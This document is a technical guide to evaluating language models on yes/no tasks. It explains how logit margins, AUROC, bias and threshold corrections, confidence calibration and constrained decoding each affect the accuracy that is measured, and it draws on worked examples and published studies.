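Questions such as "Wasn't it wrong?" are best avoided, because a yes can mean either "yes, it was" or "yes, it wasn't". Huang and colleagues found that the opening yes or no disagreed with the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to questions like this one. A parser that reads only the first word would get many of these replies wrong.

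The easiest reversals contain no negation. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked "Which city is larger?" and "Which city is smaller?", naming the two cities in both orders. For a yes/no test, an evaluator can change the correct answer without changing the grammar by swapping the names, as in "Is Paris larger than Lyon?" and "Is Lyon larger than Paris?"

This method can't separate a preference for the word "yes" from a tendency to judge claims correct, because both produce two yeses. Separating them requires a question about the same claim, such as "Is this claim incorrect?" "Incorrect" or "false" is a better choice than "not correct", which greatly lowered models' accuracy in the test by Hasan and colleagues.

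Before using any reversal, the evaluator should try it on a few dozen items that are easy for the model. If accuracy is close to 100% on the original wording but much lower on the reversed one, the reversed wording is itself causing errors, and the stance and bias calculated from that pair of wordings will be misleading.

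## Using answer probabilities to find a misplaced threshold

Models B and D in the first section both answered yes to every item. Only the probabilities behind their answers showed that Model D had a misplaced threshold, while Model B had no information about the correct answers. An evaluator can use the logit margin to make the same distinction with real models.

### Reading the logit margin

The evaluator reads the margin at the point where the answer begins. At temperature 1, it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, because softmax divides both by the same number:

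margin = z(yes) − z(no) = ln(p(yes) / p(no))

A margin of 0 means yes and no are equally likely, and a margin of 3 means yes is about 20 times as likely as no. Interfaces that provide token probabilities usually return them as logarithms (log-probabilities), so the evaluator can calculate the margin by subtracting the log-probability of no from that of yes.

"Yes", "yes" and " yes" with a leading space are different tokens, and a model may spread its probability over all of them. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, where models judge their own solutions to maths problems, add up the variants of each answer and calculate

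p(YES) = total for yes / (total for yes + total for no)

Here is an invented case in which this changes the answer:

| Token | "Yes" | "yes" | " yes" | "No" | "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 30% | 9% | 6% | 35% | 5% |

If only the capitalised tokens are counted, "no" has a probability of 35% and "yes" 30%, a margin of −0.15 in log probability. If all the variants are counted, "yes" has 45% and "no" 40%, a margin of +0.12. The evaluator has to add the probabilities of each answer's variants, not their logarithms.

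The other 15% belongs to tokens that are neither "yes" nor "no". This share is worth recording because a margin means little if the model would rarely have begun with either word. The first token can also disagree with the answer the model goes on to write. Some interfaces list only the 20 most probable tokens. If no variant of "no" is on the list, the margin is unknown, but the evaluator can still rank the items by the probability of "yes".

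### Measuring separation with AUROC

Suppose a model produces these margins on six items:

| Correct answer | Margins |
|---|---|
| Yes | 4.1, 3.6, 3.0 |
| No | 3.2, 2.5, 2.1 |

All six margins are positive, so the model answers yes every time and scores 50%. Even the lowest margin, 2.1, corresponds to an 89% probability of yes. But the items whose correct answer is yes mostly have higher margins than those whose correct answer is no.

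AUROC measures this by comparing every yes item with every no item, which makes nine pairs here. The yes items with margins of 4.1 and 3.6 are higher than all three no items, and the yes item at 3.0 is higher than two of them but lower than the one at 3.2. The yes item has the higher margin in 8 of the 9 pairs, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tie counts as half a pair. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

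The AUROC calculation uses no threshold, and adding 10 to every margin would leave the result at 8/9. But it needs graded scores. If the evaluator uses only the words yes and no, many pairs are ties and AUROC equals balanced accuracy, which is 50% for this model.

The model says yes whenever the margin is above 0. If the evaluator raises that threshold to 2.8, the answers to the items with margins of 2.5 and 2.1 become no, and the model gets five of the six items right. Only the no item with a margin of 3.2 is still wrong.

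AUROC varies by chance like any other score. For margins that carry no information, its standard deviation is

√[(n_yes + n_no + 1) / (12 × n_yes × n_no)]

If the margins are random, 95% of results fall between 0.46 and 0.54 with 500 items of each kind, and between 0.42 and 0.58 with 100 of each. Six items in total are far too few, because random margins would give 8/9 or more one time in ten.

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the model separates the items but ranks them in reverse, which no threshold can fix. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) describes such a case in Laya, a model built to choose between named options. When the prompt swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no", Laya kept following the usual meanings of the words, and its AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.232.

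### Fitting the threshold on separate items

In the six-item example, the threshold of 2.8 looks good partly because we chose it after seeing the correct answers. With random margins, the best threshold for six items would still classify 4.1 of them correctly on average, and it would classify at least five correctly 30% of the time. This advantage shrinks as the test grows, but a model with no information would still average 55.8% on 100 items and 51.9% on 1,000 if the evaluator picked the best threshold for those same items.

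The evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of items and measure accuracy on another. If labelled items are scarce, cross-validation allows all of them to be used for both purposes. The evaluator splits the items into five parts, fits the threshold on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been scored. Items from the same template should stay in the same part. Otherwise, a threshold that suits only those templates will appear to work in general.

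### A misplaced threshold in Qwen3 0.6B

The September 2026 study by Villuri and colleagues applies these methods to a model that always says yes. The study's logic test uses 30 patterns of deduction, each written out in 20 topics. Each of the 600 resulting sets of premises appears twice, once with a conclusion that follows and once with that conclusion changed by a single edit, which usually switches it from affirming something to denying it or the reverse. This gives 1,200 balanced items.

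The researchers looked for information about the correct answer in the written reply, the logit margin, and the model's internal activations, which they read with a probe. They trained the probe and fitted the threshold on 29 patterns, tested both on the 30th, and repeated this for every pattern.

| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, written reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
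| Accuracy, more probable of YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy, margin with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

The 0.6B model's written answers have an AUROC of 0.500, but most of what the probe can read is still present in the output probabilities, so an evaluator doesn't need access to the model's internals to find it. (What a probe can prove about reasoning is a separate matter.)

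The fitted threshold was a margin of 2.93, which means accepting yes only when its probability is above about 95%. The threshold hardly changed from one set of 29 patterns to the next.

The 8B model's threshold, by contrast, is already about right, since its margins are positive on 53% of the items. Its 113 unreadable replies lower its score, as it got 93.7% of the readable ones right. Reading the answer from the margin raises the score to about 94% because every item then has an answer.

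Villuri and colleagues describe a misplaced threshold by its offset, the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. The offset was 4.6 for the 0.6B model. Under the equal-spread model used for d′, a margin with an AUROC of 0.887 should produce these scores on a balanced test:

| Offset | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 80% | 76% | 65% | 52% | 50% |

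The researchers then varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93) and was at chance beyond an offset of about 2.

That correlation is partly arithmetic, as the table above shows. The more informative finding is that AUROC changed much less than accuracy when the prompt changed, with a range between one-eighth and one-half as wide, depending on the model. Rewording the prompt mostly moved the threshold and had little effect on how well the answer probabilities separated "yes" items from "no" items.

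The four worked examples also improved the 0.6B model's accuracy almost entirely by correcting its threshold. The offset fell from 4.64 to 0.01, while AUROC barely changed (0.880 to 0.893).

Another 30 combinations used arbitrary letters as answers. With one order of the options, the 4B model's AUROC was 0.03, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed, and correcting the threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

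An AUROC of 0.887 does not show that the 0.6B model carries out the deductions, since counting the words shared by premises and conclusion gives 0.759 on the same items. The ant task is a better test because the proposed position alone doesn't help predict the answer. On that task, Qwen3 1.7B scored 52.5% with an AUROC of 0.799, and a new threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9%.

### Estimating the offset without fitting a threshold

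An evaluator can also estimate the model's bias directly and subtract it from every margin. Methods for doing this differ in which items they use to estimate the bias.

The oldest method uses prompts without content. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-3 on tasks with a few worked examples in the prompt. Reordering the same examples could move a 2.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on film reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%. To measure the model's bias toward one answer, they kept the examples and replaced the review with "N/A". An unbiased model would give each answer a probability of 50%, but in one case GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%.

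They then divided each answer's probability on a real item by its probability on the empty input and chose the answer with the larger result. If the empty input gives the two answers probabilities of 0.618 and 0.382, this is the same as subtracting ln(0.618 / 0.382) = 0.48 from every margin. In practice, they averaged the probabilities over three empty inputs.

This correction works badly when an item has two parts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, point out that a model may reasonably judge that "N/A" follows from "N/A", so a prompt with "N/A" in both parts isn't neutral. On a test that pairs questions with sentences, the correction lowered the accuracy of PaLM 2-S, a Google model, from 81.2% to 56.9%. On Villuri and colleagues' logic test, whose items also have two parts, it raised Qwen3 0.6B's accuracy only to 55.9%. Different placeholders there gave estimates up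 to two standard deviations apart.

Zhou and colleagues use the real items instead. They average the scores over a batch of items and subtract that average from each score, which requires no answer key. About 10 items were enough for good results. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the correction raised accuracy from near chance for both models tested, from 50.7% to 61.1% for PaLM 2-S and from 51.4% to 64.8% for the larger PaLM 2-L.

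The threshold that balances the answers isn't always the most accurate. In the six-item example, subtracting the average margin of 3.08 produces three yeses and three noes, but only four of these answers are right, compared with five for a threshold of 2.8.

The method also depends on the batch's mix of yes and no items. Suppose margins average 4 on yes items and 2 on no items. In a balanced batch, the overall average is 3, halfway between them. In a batch with 90% yes items, it is 3.8, and using that as the threshold would make the model wrongly answer no to many yes items.

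RBCorr, the method of Bhatt and Ivanova, avoids this because half of its 100 calibration items have the answer yes and half have the answer no. They repeated the procedure with 100 random choices of those items and found that larger sets helped only a little. The table shows the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of yes/no questions:

| Questions | Uncorrected | Content-free prompts | Batch average | RBCorr |
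|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| Reading | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Properties of things | 79.0% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Everyday situations | 65.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% |

RBCorr and the batch average give similar results, which makes sense because both subtract an average over real items. The content-free method matches them on some sets but does much worse on the reading questions.

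The items used to estimate a model's bias matter more than the formula used to correct it. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), Bhatt and Ivanova measured 16 models' preference for yes or no with no question in the prompt. Subtracting this preference removed only 56% of the average bias in one condition. In another, it changed the bias by −208%, which leaves a bias of about the same size in the opposite direction. Subtracting an estimate based on other questions in the same dataset removed between 91% and 106% of the bias.

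A correction also has to match the model, the prompt and the dataset. In the RBCorr study, corrections from another model or another prompt achieved at least 80% of the usual benefit in only about 10% of cases. Corrections from another dataset did so in 22% of cases.

### What a known 50/50 balance adds

On a balanced test, half of the correct answers are yes. Knowing this is enough to set the threshold at the median margin, so that the model says yes to exactly half the items. For Qwen3 0.6B, the median threshold scored 81.0%, the same as the fitted threshold.

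As with Model B, moving the threshold can't create skill. But using the test's balance to set the threshold adds information that the model doesn't have when it answers one question at a time, and makes the threshold depend on all the other items in the test. A labelled calibration set also adds information from outside the question being answered.

The corrected score therefore measures how much information the margins contain, while the original score measures how well the model would perform for a user as it is. Evaluators should report both. The corrected score also describes the performance a user would get if they can apply a threshold fitted in advance for the same prompt and similar questions. Using the median as the threshold usually isn't an option in practice, because the share of yes answers is unknown. If only 5% of real cases are yes, a median threshold would still label half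 of all cases yes.

### Label collapse and what remains after the correction

A bias correction can balance a model's answers without improving them. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, October 2026) shows this. Guo and Yuan gave five models with 8 to 9 billion parameters a few worked examples followed by a text to classify, and changed only the words used as labels. Two of the models write from left to right, and three are diffusion models, which fill in several positions over repeated passes.

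The label words strongly affected the models' answers. With "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" to almost everything, but with "strong" and "weak", all five worked normally. With "yes" and "no", the two left-to-right models answered "yes" nearly every time, while the diffusion models gave a reasonable mix.

Guo and Yuan use the term "label collapse" for cases where a model gives the same label to nearly every item and its accuracy is close to chance. With eight worked examples, they found label collapse in 45 of 86 combinations of model and label pair. After they subtracted the average margin in each combination, all 45 returned to a balanced mix of answers, and accuracy recovered in 36.

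Guo and Yuan interpret the result for all 45 combinations as evidence of a bias that doesn't depend on the item. This seems too strong, because subtracting the average would balance almost any set of margins, including random ones. The real test is accuracy after the subtraction. In 36 combinations, the margins contained useful information that the offset had hidden. In the other nine, they found no useful information in the corrected margins, so the balanced answers were no more accurate than guessing.

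The pattern was similar on three new pairs of label words. All 298 collapsed conditions became balanced, and 207 of them reached an accuracy of at least 70%. With 200 items per condition, 58% is already significantly above chance, so some of the remaining 91 may contain weak information. AUROC would show this without any correction, because it doesn't change when every margin shifts by the same amount.

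Content-free prompts repaired only 16 of the 45 original cases. They usually failed where the bias they measured was much smaller than the actual offset. Guo and Yuan treat the batch average as a way to locate the bias rather than as a fix for a working system, because computing it requires the test items.

### Confidence calibration is a different property

Zhao and colleagues called their method calibration, but the word more often refers to whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives yes a probability of 80% on each of 100 items, yes should be correct on about 80 of them.

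A reliability curve shows this. The evaluator sorts the items into bins by their probability of yes, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and plots the share of yes items in each bin against the average probability. A well-calibrated model stays close to the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share of yes items in bin b − average p(yes) in bin b|

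The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the probability of yes and the outcome, which is 1 for a yes item and 0 for a no item:

Brier = (1/n) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. Here are three invented models on a balanced test:

| Probability of yes | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every item | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 95% on yes items, 85% on no items | 50% | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
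| 80% on half the items, 20% on the rest, and right 80% of the time | 80% | 0.80 | 0 | 0.16 |

The model that always gives 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities carry no information about the items. The model with 95% and 85% has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, although a threshold of 90% would classify every item correctly. ECE therefore can't show whether a model's probabilities distinguish items whose answer is yes from those whose answer is no.

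Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides every margin by the same positive number. This doesn't change which margins are above 0, so accuracy stays the same. Dividing the second model's margins by 100 puts all its probabilities just above 50% and brings its ECE below 0.01, but the model still answers yes to every question and scores 50%. Correcting a misplaced threshold requires subtracting a constant from every margin.

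Calibration and separation also differ in real models. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), Microsoft-Decision-1 was badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.331, but its AUROC was 0.811. In *Chinese Decision* (2026), the largest of three model sizes, with 4 billion parameters, ranked its own errors best despite a higher ECE.

Both studies measure whether correct answers get more confidence than incorrect ones, not whether "yes" items get higher margins than "no" items. The third model in the table is always 80% confident in the answer it chooses, so its AUROC for separating its correct answers from its mistakes is 0.5, even though it separates "yes" items from "no" items well. Evaluators should check which AUROC a paper reports before comparing it with their own.

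### When the interface hides token probabilities

Missing log-probabilities may be due to a request setting, which is worth checking first. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported receiving log-probabilities with reasoning turned off, but an empty list when the request also required a structured output format. Asking for a plain one-word answer may avoid the problem.

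If the probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can sample each item repeatedly and use its share of yes answers as its score. If the model has a 5% probability of answering no on one item and 2% on another, 30 runs will produce at least one no 79% of the time on the first and 45% of the time on the second. The method therefore picks up some of the difference, but it takes 30 times as many runs. Many items will tie at 30 yes answers out of 30, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. A low AUROC from samples is therefore only weak evidence against separation, though a high one is good evidence for it.

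When a model reasons before answering, each sample has to be a complete run with its own reasoning, as in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026). The share of yes answers then reflects differences between chains of reasoning as well as uncertainty about the final yes or no.

A simpler substitute is to ask the model for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer is yes, but models tend to repeat a few round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026), Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values across a set of film reviews, and it gave 95% more than half the time. In *TASR* (2026), 96.5% of the stated values were identical. The logit margin was much more useful there, with a Brier score of 0.199 after calibration, compared with 0.235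 for stated confidence and 0.246 for a baseline with no information.

Stated confidence isn't always worse, though. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how well three methods separated Qwen3-32B's correct answers from its mistakes on four classification tasks. The average AUROC was 0.661 for stated confidence, 0.623 for token probabilities and 0.573 for agreement among four samples. Agreement among four samples can take only a few values, which probably explains part of its low AUROC.

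The evaluator can also try to move the threshold by adding a balanced set of worked examples to the prompt or by telling the model to say yes only if it is certain. If accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the original score understated what the model can do. But without the margins, the evaluator cannot tell whether the new prompt moved the threshold or helped the model with the task.

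## Testing whether the answer format changes the result

A model forced to answer yes or no might otherwise have written something else, or might have needed a few lines of reasoning first. To test whether the format explains a score near 50%, the evaluator can give the model the same items in several formats and compare the answers item by item.

### How constrained decoding works

In constrained decoding, the program works out at each step which tokens could continue a permitted answer, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

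forced probability = original probability / total probability of all permitted tokens

The decoder picks a token that the format allows, adds it to the reply and repeats. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a format that permits only "Yes." and "No." The first token must begin one of these two answers. After "Yes", only the full stop is allowed, and then the reply ends.

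Suppose yes has a probability of 0.02, no has 0.01, and all other tokens together have 0.97. If the program blocks the other tokens, yes rises to 0.02 / 0.03 = 67% and no to 33%. This looks like a clear preference, but without the block the model would have begun with a different token 97 times out of 100. The logit margin between yes and no doesn't reveal the problem, because yes is twice as likely as no both before and after blocking. The evaluator should therefore record the total probability of yes and no before the program applies the block.

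Blocking can even reverse a preference if an answer takes several tokens. Suppose the permitted answers are "valid" and "invalid", and the model splits "invalid" into "in" and "valid". The first token is "valid" with a probability of 10% and "in" with 30%, mostly because the model would go on to write "in this case". Blocking all other first tokens raises the probability of "in" to 75%. Only "valid" can then follow it, so the model gives the answer "invalid" with that same probability.

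But if the model would have followed "in" with "valid" only 5% of the time, the complete answer "invalid" had a probability of 1.5%, compared with 10% for "valid". "Valid" therefore has 87% of the two answers' combined probability. Lee and colleagues call token-by-token blocking myopic because it doesn't account for what is likely to follow each permitted token. With only two permitted answers, the evaluator can avoid this by calculating the probability of each complete answer.

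### How much probability the permitted answers have

Guo and colleagues call the total probability of the answer options' first tokens the option mass, and treat a median below 50% as a warning. In their forecasting task, Qwen3 models answered a quoted question instead of giving a forecast, and the median option mass was at most about one in 70 million. When they wrote the beginning of the reply for the model, the median rose above 99%, and the average AUROC of the forecasts rose from 0.49 to 0.62.

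Answers can still be informative when option mass is low. The same researchers examined a program that shows a model its own answer, asks whether that answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True". On trivia questions, "True" and "False" had a combined median probability of at most one in 20 million, because the models were about to write the labels "(A)" or "(B)" instead. The probability of "True" alone had an AUROC of 0.47 for telling correct answers from wrong ones, but dividing it by the total for "True" and "False" raised the AUROC to 0.86. The evaluator should use option mass to decide which results to inspect, and AUROC to decide whether they contain information.

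Option mass varies widely between models. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), where models choose a number, the probability of a valid number ranges from nearly 100% to less than 0.01%. The lowest value came from a condition in which the researchers had already begun the model's reply, so option mass needs checking even when this remedy is used.

A missing space at the end of the prompt can also lower the option mass. In tests by Guo and colleagues, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B often produced a space or line break first because their prompts ended without one. Adding a space to the start of each option can be worse, since all the options may then begin with the same token. The option mass would be close to 100%, but the first token couldn't distinguish yes from no.

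### When the first token isn't the answer

Guo and colleagues review 2024 research that compared a model's most probable first token with the answer in its written reply. The two sometimes differed, even when the prompt told the model to start with a single letter. Later work has distinguished several causes of this mismatch.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways the first token of a reply can fail to show the model's answer. The reply may begin with other words, such as "I believe the answer is", which results in a low option mass (the total probability of the permitted answer tokens). The reply may also begin with a permitted token that isn't the answer. In a yes/no test, "No doubt about it, the conclusion follows" begins with "no" but means yes. The option mass can be close to 100% in this second case,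 so the evaluator has to read some complete replies to notice the problem.

A third cause is that the model answers a different question from the one it was asked, as in the 2026 forecasting task of Guo and colleagues. The question quoted in the prompt ended with an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D. When the researchers deleted that instruction, the three Qwen3 models no longer had a letter as their most probable first token on any item. A yes/no test has the same weakness if it quotes a question with its instructions and then asks whether a proposed answer is correct.

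### Comparing five formats on the same items

| Format | Instruction | Blocked tokens | What the evaluator reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Reason, then say yes or no | None | Final verdict |
| One word | Reply with only yes or no | None | Reply |
| Forced answer | Reply with only yes or no | Everything except yes and no | Reply |
| Reasoning, then forced answer | Reason, then say yes or no | Everything except yes and no, after the reasoning | Final answer |
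| First-token scoring | Reply with only yes or no | None | Probabilities of yes and no |

The one-word and forced formats use the same prompt, so any difference between them comes from blocking every output except the permitted answers. The difference between the free-text and one-word formats shows how much worse the model does when it can't reason in writing. At temperature 0, first-token scoring should give the same answer as the forced format on every item if each answer is a single token. Any disagreement suggests an error in the set-up, such as a missing space.

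Here are the accuracies of three invented models:

| Model | Free text | One word | Forced answer | Reasoning, then forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 82% | 54% | 54% | 82% |
| G | 82% | 79% | 55% | 81% |
| H | 51% | 50% | 50% | 51% |

Model F needs to write out its reasoning. Model G can answer in one word, but something is wrong with the way the program blocks other answers. It may permit "yes" and "no" but block "Yes" and "No", the spellings the model would have used. Model H scores near chance in every format, so the format probably isn't the cause.

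If one format needs much longer instructions, the evaluator should add a version with equally detailed instructions but no required format. Fan (2026) did this in *Capacity, Not Format*, using 100 hard maths problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a short request to think step by step, 80.7% with detailed instructions to answer in prose, and 52.5% with similar instructions to answer in JSON. The longer instructions therefore explain about 8 of the 36 points lost between the short request and JSON.

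### McNemar's test

Suppose a model answers 1,000 items twice, first in free text and then with a forced answer. It gets 460 right both times and 370 wrong both times. Another 130 are right only in free text, and 40 are right only with the forced answer. Its accuracy is 59% in free text and 50% with the forced answer.

The 830 items with the same result in both formats don't show which format is better, so McNemar's test uses only the other 170. If the format made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either format, and about 85 would favour each. With b = 130 and c = 40, the test statistic is

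z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 90 / √170 = 6.9

This is far beyond 1.96, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

which gives 6.5 to 11.5 points. If fewer than about 25 items change, the exact binomial test is safer. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 competition maths problems and found 10 that it solved only in free text and 3 that it solved only in JSON. The exact test gives a p of 0.09, so the drop of 5.3 points could easily be luck.

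On another set of 500 questions, Opus 4.7 got 41 right only in free text and 40 right only in JSON. Its total score differed by just one question between the formats, although the result changed on 81 questions. Some of these changes would probably also occur between two runs in the same format, so the evaluator should run one format twice to estimate how many.

Splitting the changed items by their correct answer also helps. Suppose the model gets 130 items wrong only under the constraint, and the correct answer to 120 of them is no. It gets another 40 right only under the constraint, and the correct answer to 38 of them is yes. The constraint has then mostly made the model say yes more often, and a threshold correction may recover much of the lost accuracy.

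Unreadable replies can distort the comparison in the other direction. If 200 free-text replies are unreadable and the model guesses when forced to answer those items, its overall accuracy rises by about 10 points even though its reasoning has not improved. Repeating the test on only the items with a readable answer in both formats avoids this distortion.

### The "constraint tax" in small models

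In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) measured the effect of using constrained decoding to make small models follow a schema, a list of the fields that a JSON reply must contain. The main test used 1,000 short synthetic problems for each of three models: Qwen2.5 0.5B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and SmolLM2 1.7B.

| | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema forced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid replies | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Correct answers | 19.7% | 11.0% |
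| Correct answers in valid replies | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Wrong answers in valid replies | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The loss is 8.7 points if correct answers in malformed JSON are counted, but only 1.0 point if they aren't. The first figure better measures lost reasoning.

Much of the loss came from two-step arithmetic, where accuracy fell from 32.2% when the prompt only requested JSON to 5.3% when the schema was forced. With the request alone, 3.3% of the replies were both correct and valid, so about nine in ten correct answers were in replies that broke the schema. The models may have written out their calculations in those replies, which the forced schema would have prevented.

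In a separate test, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries. All the replies were valid with and without a forced schema, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when the schema was forced. All 104 incorrect entries under the forced schema had a wrong duration, and 102 of them had no other error. In one case, the model booked a 30-minute meeting for 180 minutes. Because the errors were concentrated in one field, a problem with how the decoder handled that number seems more likely than a general loss of reasoning.

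The published averages imply that SmolLM2's accuracy rose from about 13% to 18.7% under the constraint, and its validity rate rose by 53 points. It had more to gain because it had been poor at producing JSON on its own. Its score also depended on the program that ran it, unlike the two Qwen models' scores.

### What 33.3% means on the true/false problems

One group of Ray's problems looks like a balanced binary task. The model receives the truth values of A and B, then the definitions of C ("A and not B") and D ("C or B"). It has to say whether D is true.

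When forced to follow the schema, the models gave valid replies to all 600 items but got only 33.3% right. If the schema allowed only "true" and "false", this would be far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ray calls the schema a "minimal answer JSON schema" but doesn't print it. The answer key stores every answer as text, so the schema may have accepted any text, not just "true" or "false".

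The labels probably aren't balanced either. D is true whenever A or B is true, which happens in three of the four possible combinations. If the generator chose A and B at random, about 75% of the correct answers are "true". A model that always says "true" would score 75%, and one that always says "false" would score 25%. A model that says "true" one time in six, regardless of the problem, would score 33.3%.

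An average over three models can also hide very different behaviour. If one model always output "true", one always output "false" and one always output something else, they would score 75%, 25% and 0%, an average of 33.3%. The published score therefore can't show whether the constraint harmed the models' logic. To make such a result interpretable, an evaluator should publish the permitted values, the number of items with each correct answer, and each model's count of "true", "false" and other answers.

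### Do larger models lose accuracy too?

Ray's models all have 3 billion parameters or fewer. Qwen2.5 3B, tested separately, still fell from 39.0% to 23.7%, so the loss persists at the top of that range.

Fan tested larger models, but only by requesting JSON or using the providers' own JSON and tool-calling features, not by enforcing a strict schema token by token. Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy mainly because the detailed JSON format made its replies longer, and 49% of them reached the 2,048-token limit. With a limit of 8,192, it scored 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3% although none of its replies were cut off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but only 60% and 63% in two later runs with the detailed JSON format. Fan attributes this drop to a change in the provider's service, but the drop still weakens the claim that strong models are immune.

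In the result most relevant to yes/no tests, which used a simpler format, GPT-4o scored 56.3% when it could reason freely, 17.0% when the JSON had only an answer field, and 58.7% when the JSON also had a field for reasoning. The score fell because the answer-only version left no room for reasoning, and JSON itself did no apparent harm.

A model can do well in one forced format and badly in another. Lee and colleagues tested token blocking on larger models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly higher with a forced JSON schema than in free text. GPT-5.4-nano also did well with JSON on maths problems, but its accuracy fell by 59 points when the researchers forced it to use XML, a similar format. It often wrote a placeholder, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints", where the answer should have been.

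### Are constraints or prompts at fault?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions significantly reduce models' reasoning ability. Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were to blame. One prompt for a forced JSON reply contained the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the required fields. Kurt reran three of the tasks with Llama 3 8B and better prompts, and structured replies scored slightly higher than unstructured ones on all three.

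Kurt works for .txt, which sells structured generation, and the improvements were small. On one task with 150 questions, the score rose from 73% to 77%, a difference of about six questions. This would be significant under McNemar's test only if no answer changed from right to wrong. The objection to the prompts is still sound, and Kurt's figures are good evidence against a large, unavoidable loss in accuracy.

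In a later study, *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) controlled the prompts more carefully by giving GPT-4o the same fields for reasoning and the answer in plain text and in three structured formats. They report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which are 24 combinations of task and format, each judged at two significance thresholds. At the usual 5% threshold, 22 of the 24 combinations showed no effect. But some tests were too small to rule one out. On one task, accuracy rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but the difference wasn't significant.

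Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. They used the same prompt with and without constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format. In six open models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and blocking tokens lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, only 3 showed the effect solely when tokens were blocked.

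This agrees with other evidence that an instruction can change how much a model writes. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B not to use commas, and its replies became 57% shorter.

Schall and de Melo found in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* that constrained decoding often helps base models but often harms instruction-tuned ones on tasks that require generating text.

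The evidence gives good reason to distrust a near-chance score from a format that leaves no room for reasoning, but it doesn't support a general rule that constraints harm reasoning. Ray found a larger loss from forcing the format than Lee and colleagues did, perhaps partly because Ray's schema contained only an answer, while theirs also had a place for reasoning.

### Reasoning first and constraining later

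In Nguyen and colleagues' method, the model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, such as the opening brace of a JSON object, and the program then starts blocking tokens. The answer is always readable, and the format adds just 10 to 20 tokens.

One of their tests asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, which has two possible answers. Llama 3 8B scored 77.4% with this method, compared with 69.5% when a second model extracted the answers from free text. Gemma 2 9B scored about 76% either way. The model could reason freely in both conditions, so Llama's improvement probably comes from more reliable answer extraction.

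Another option is to make two requests, one for a free-text answer and one to put it into the required format. Lee and colleagues found that this significantly improved accuracy over a single request in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model use its built-in reasoning before giving a formatted answer improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. In Fan's study, reasoning first and formatting afterwards raised Haiku 4.5's score from 54.3% to 82.0%, close to its 89.0% in free text.

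Ray also reports that the calendar task returned to 91.5% with delayed formatting, but this isn't independent evidence, because a program just reformatted the replies from the condition that had already scored 91.5%. A small separate experiment on four models is more informative. Accuracy across the models was 26.8% with an answer-only schema, 36.5% when the schema had room for a short explanation, and 40.7% when the model reasoned first.

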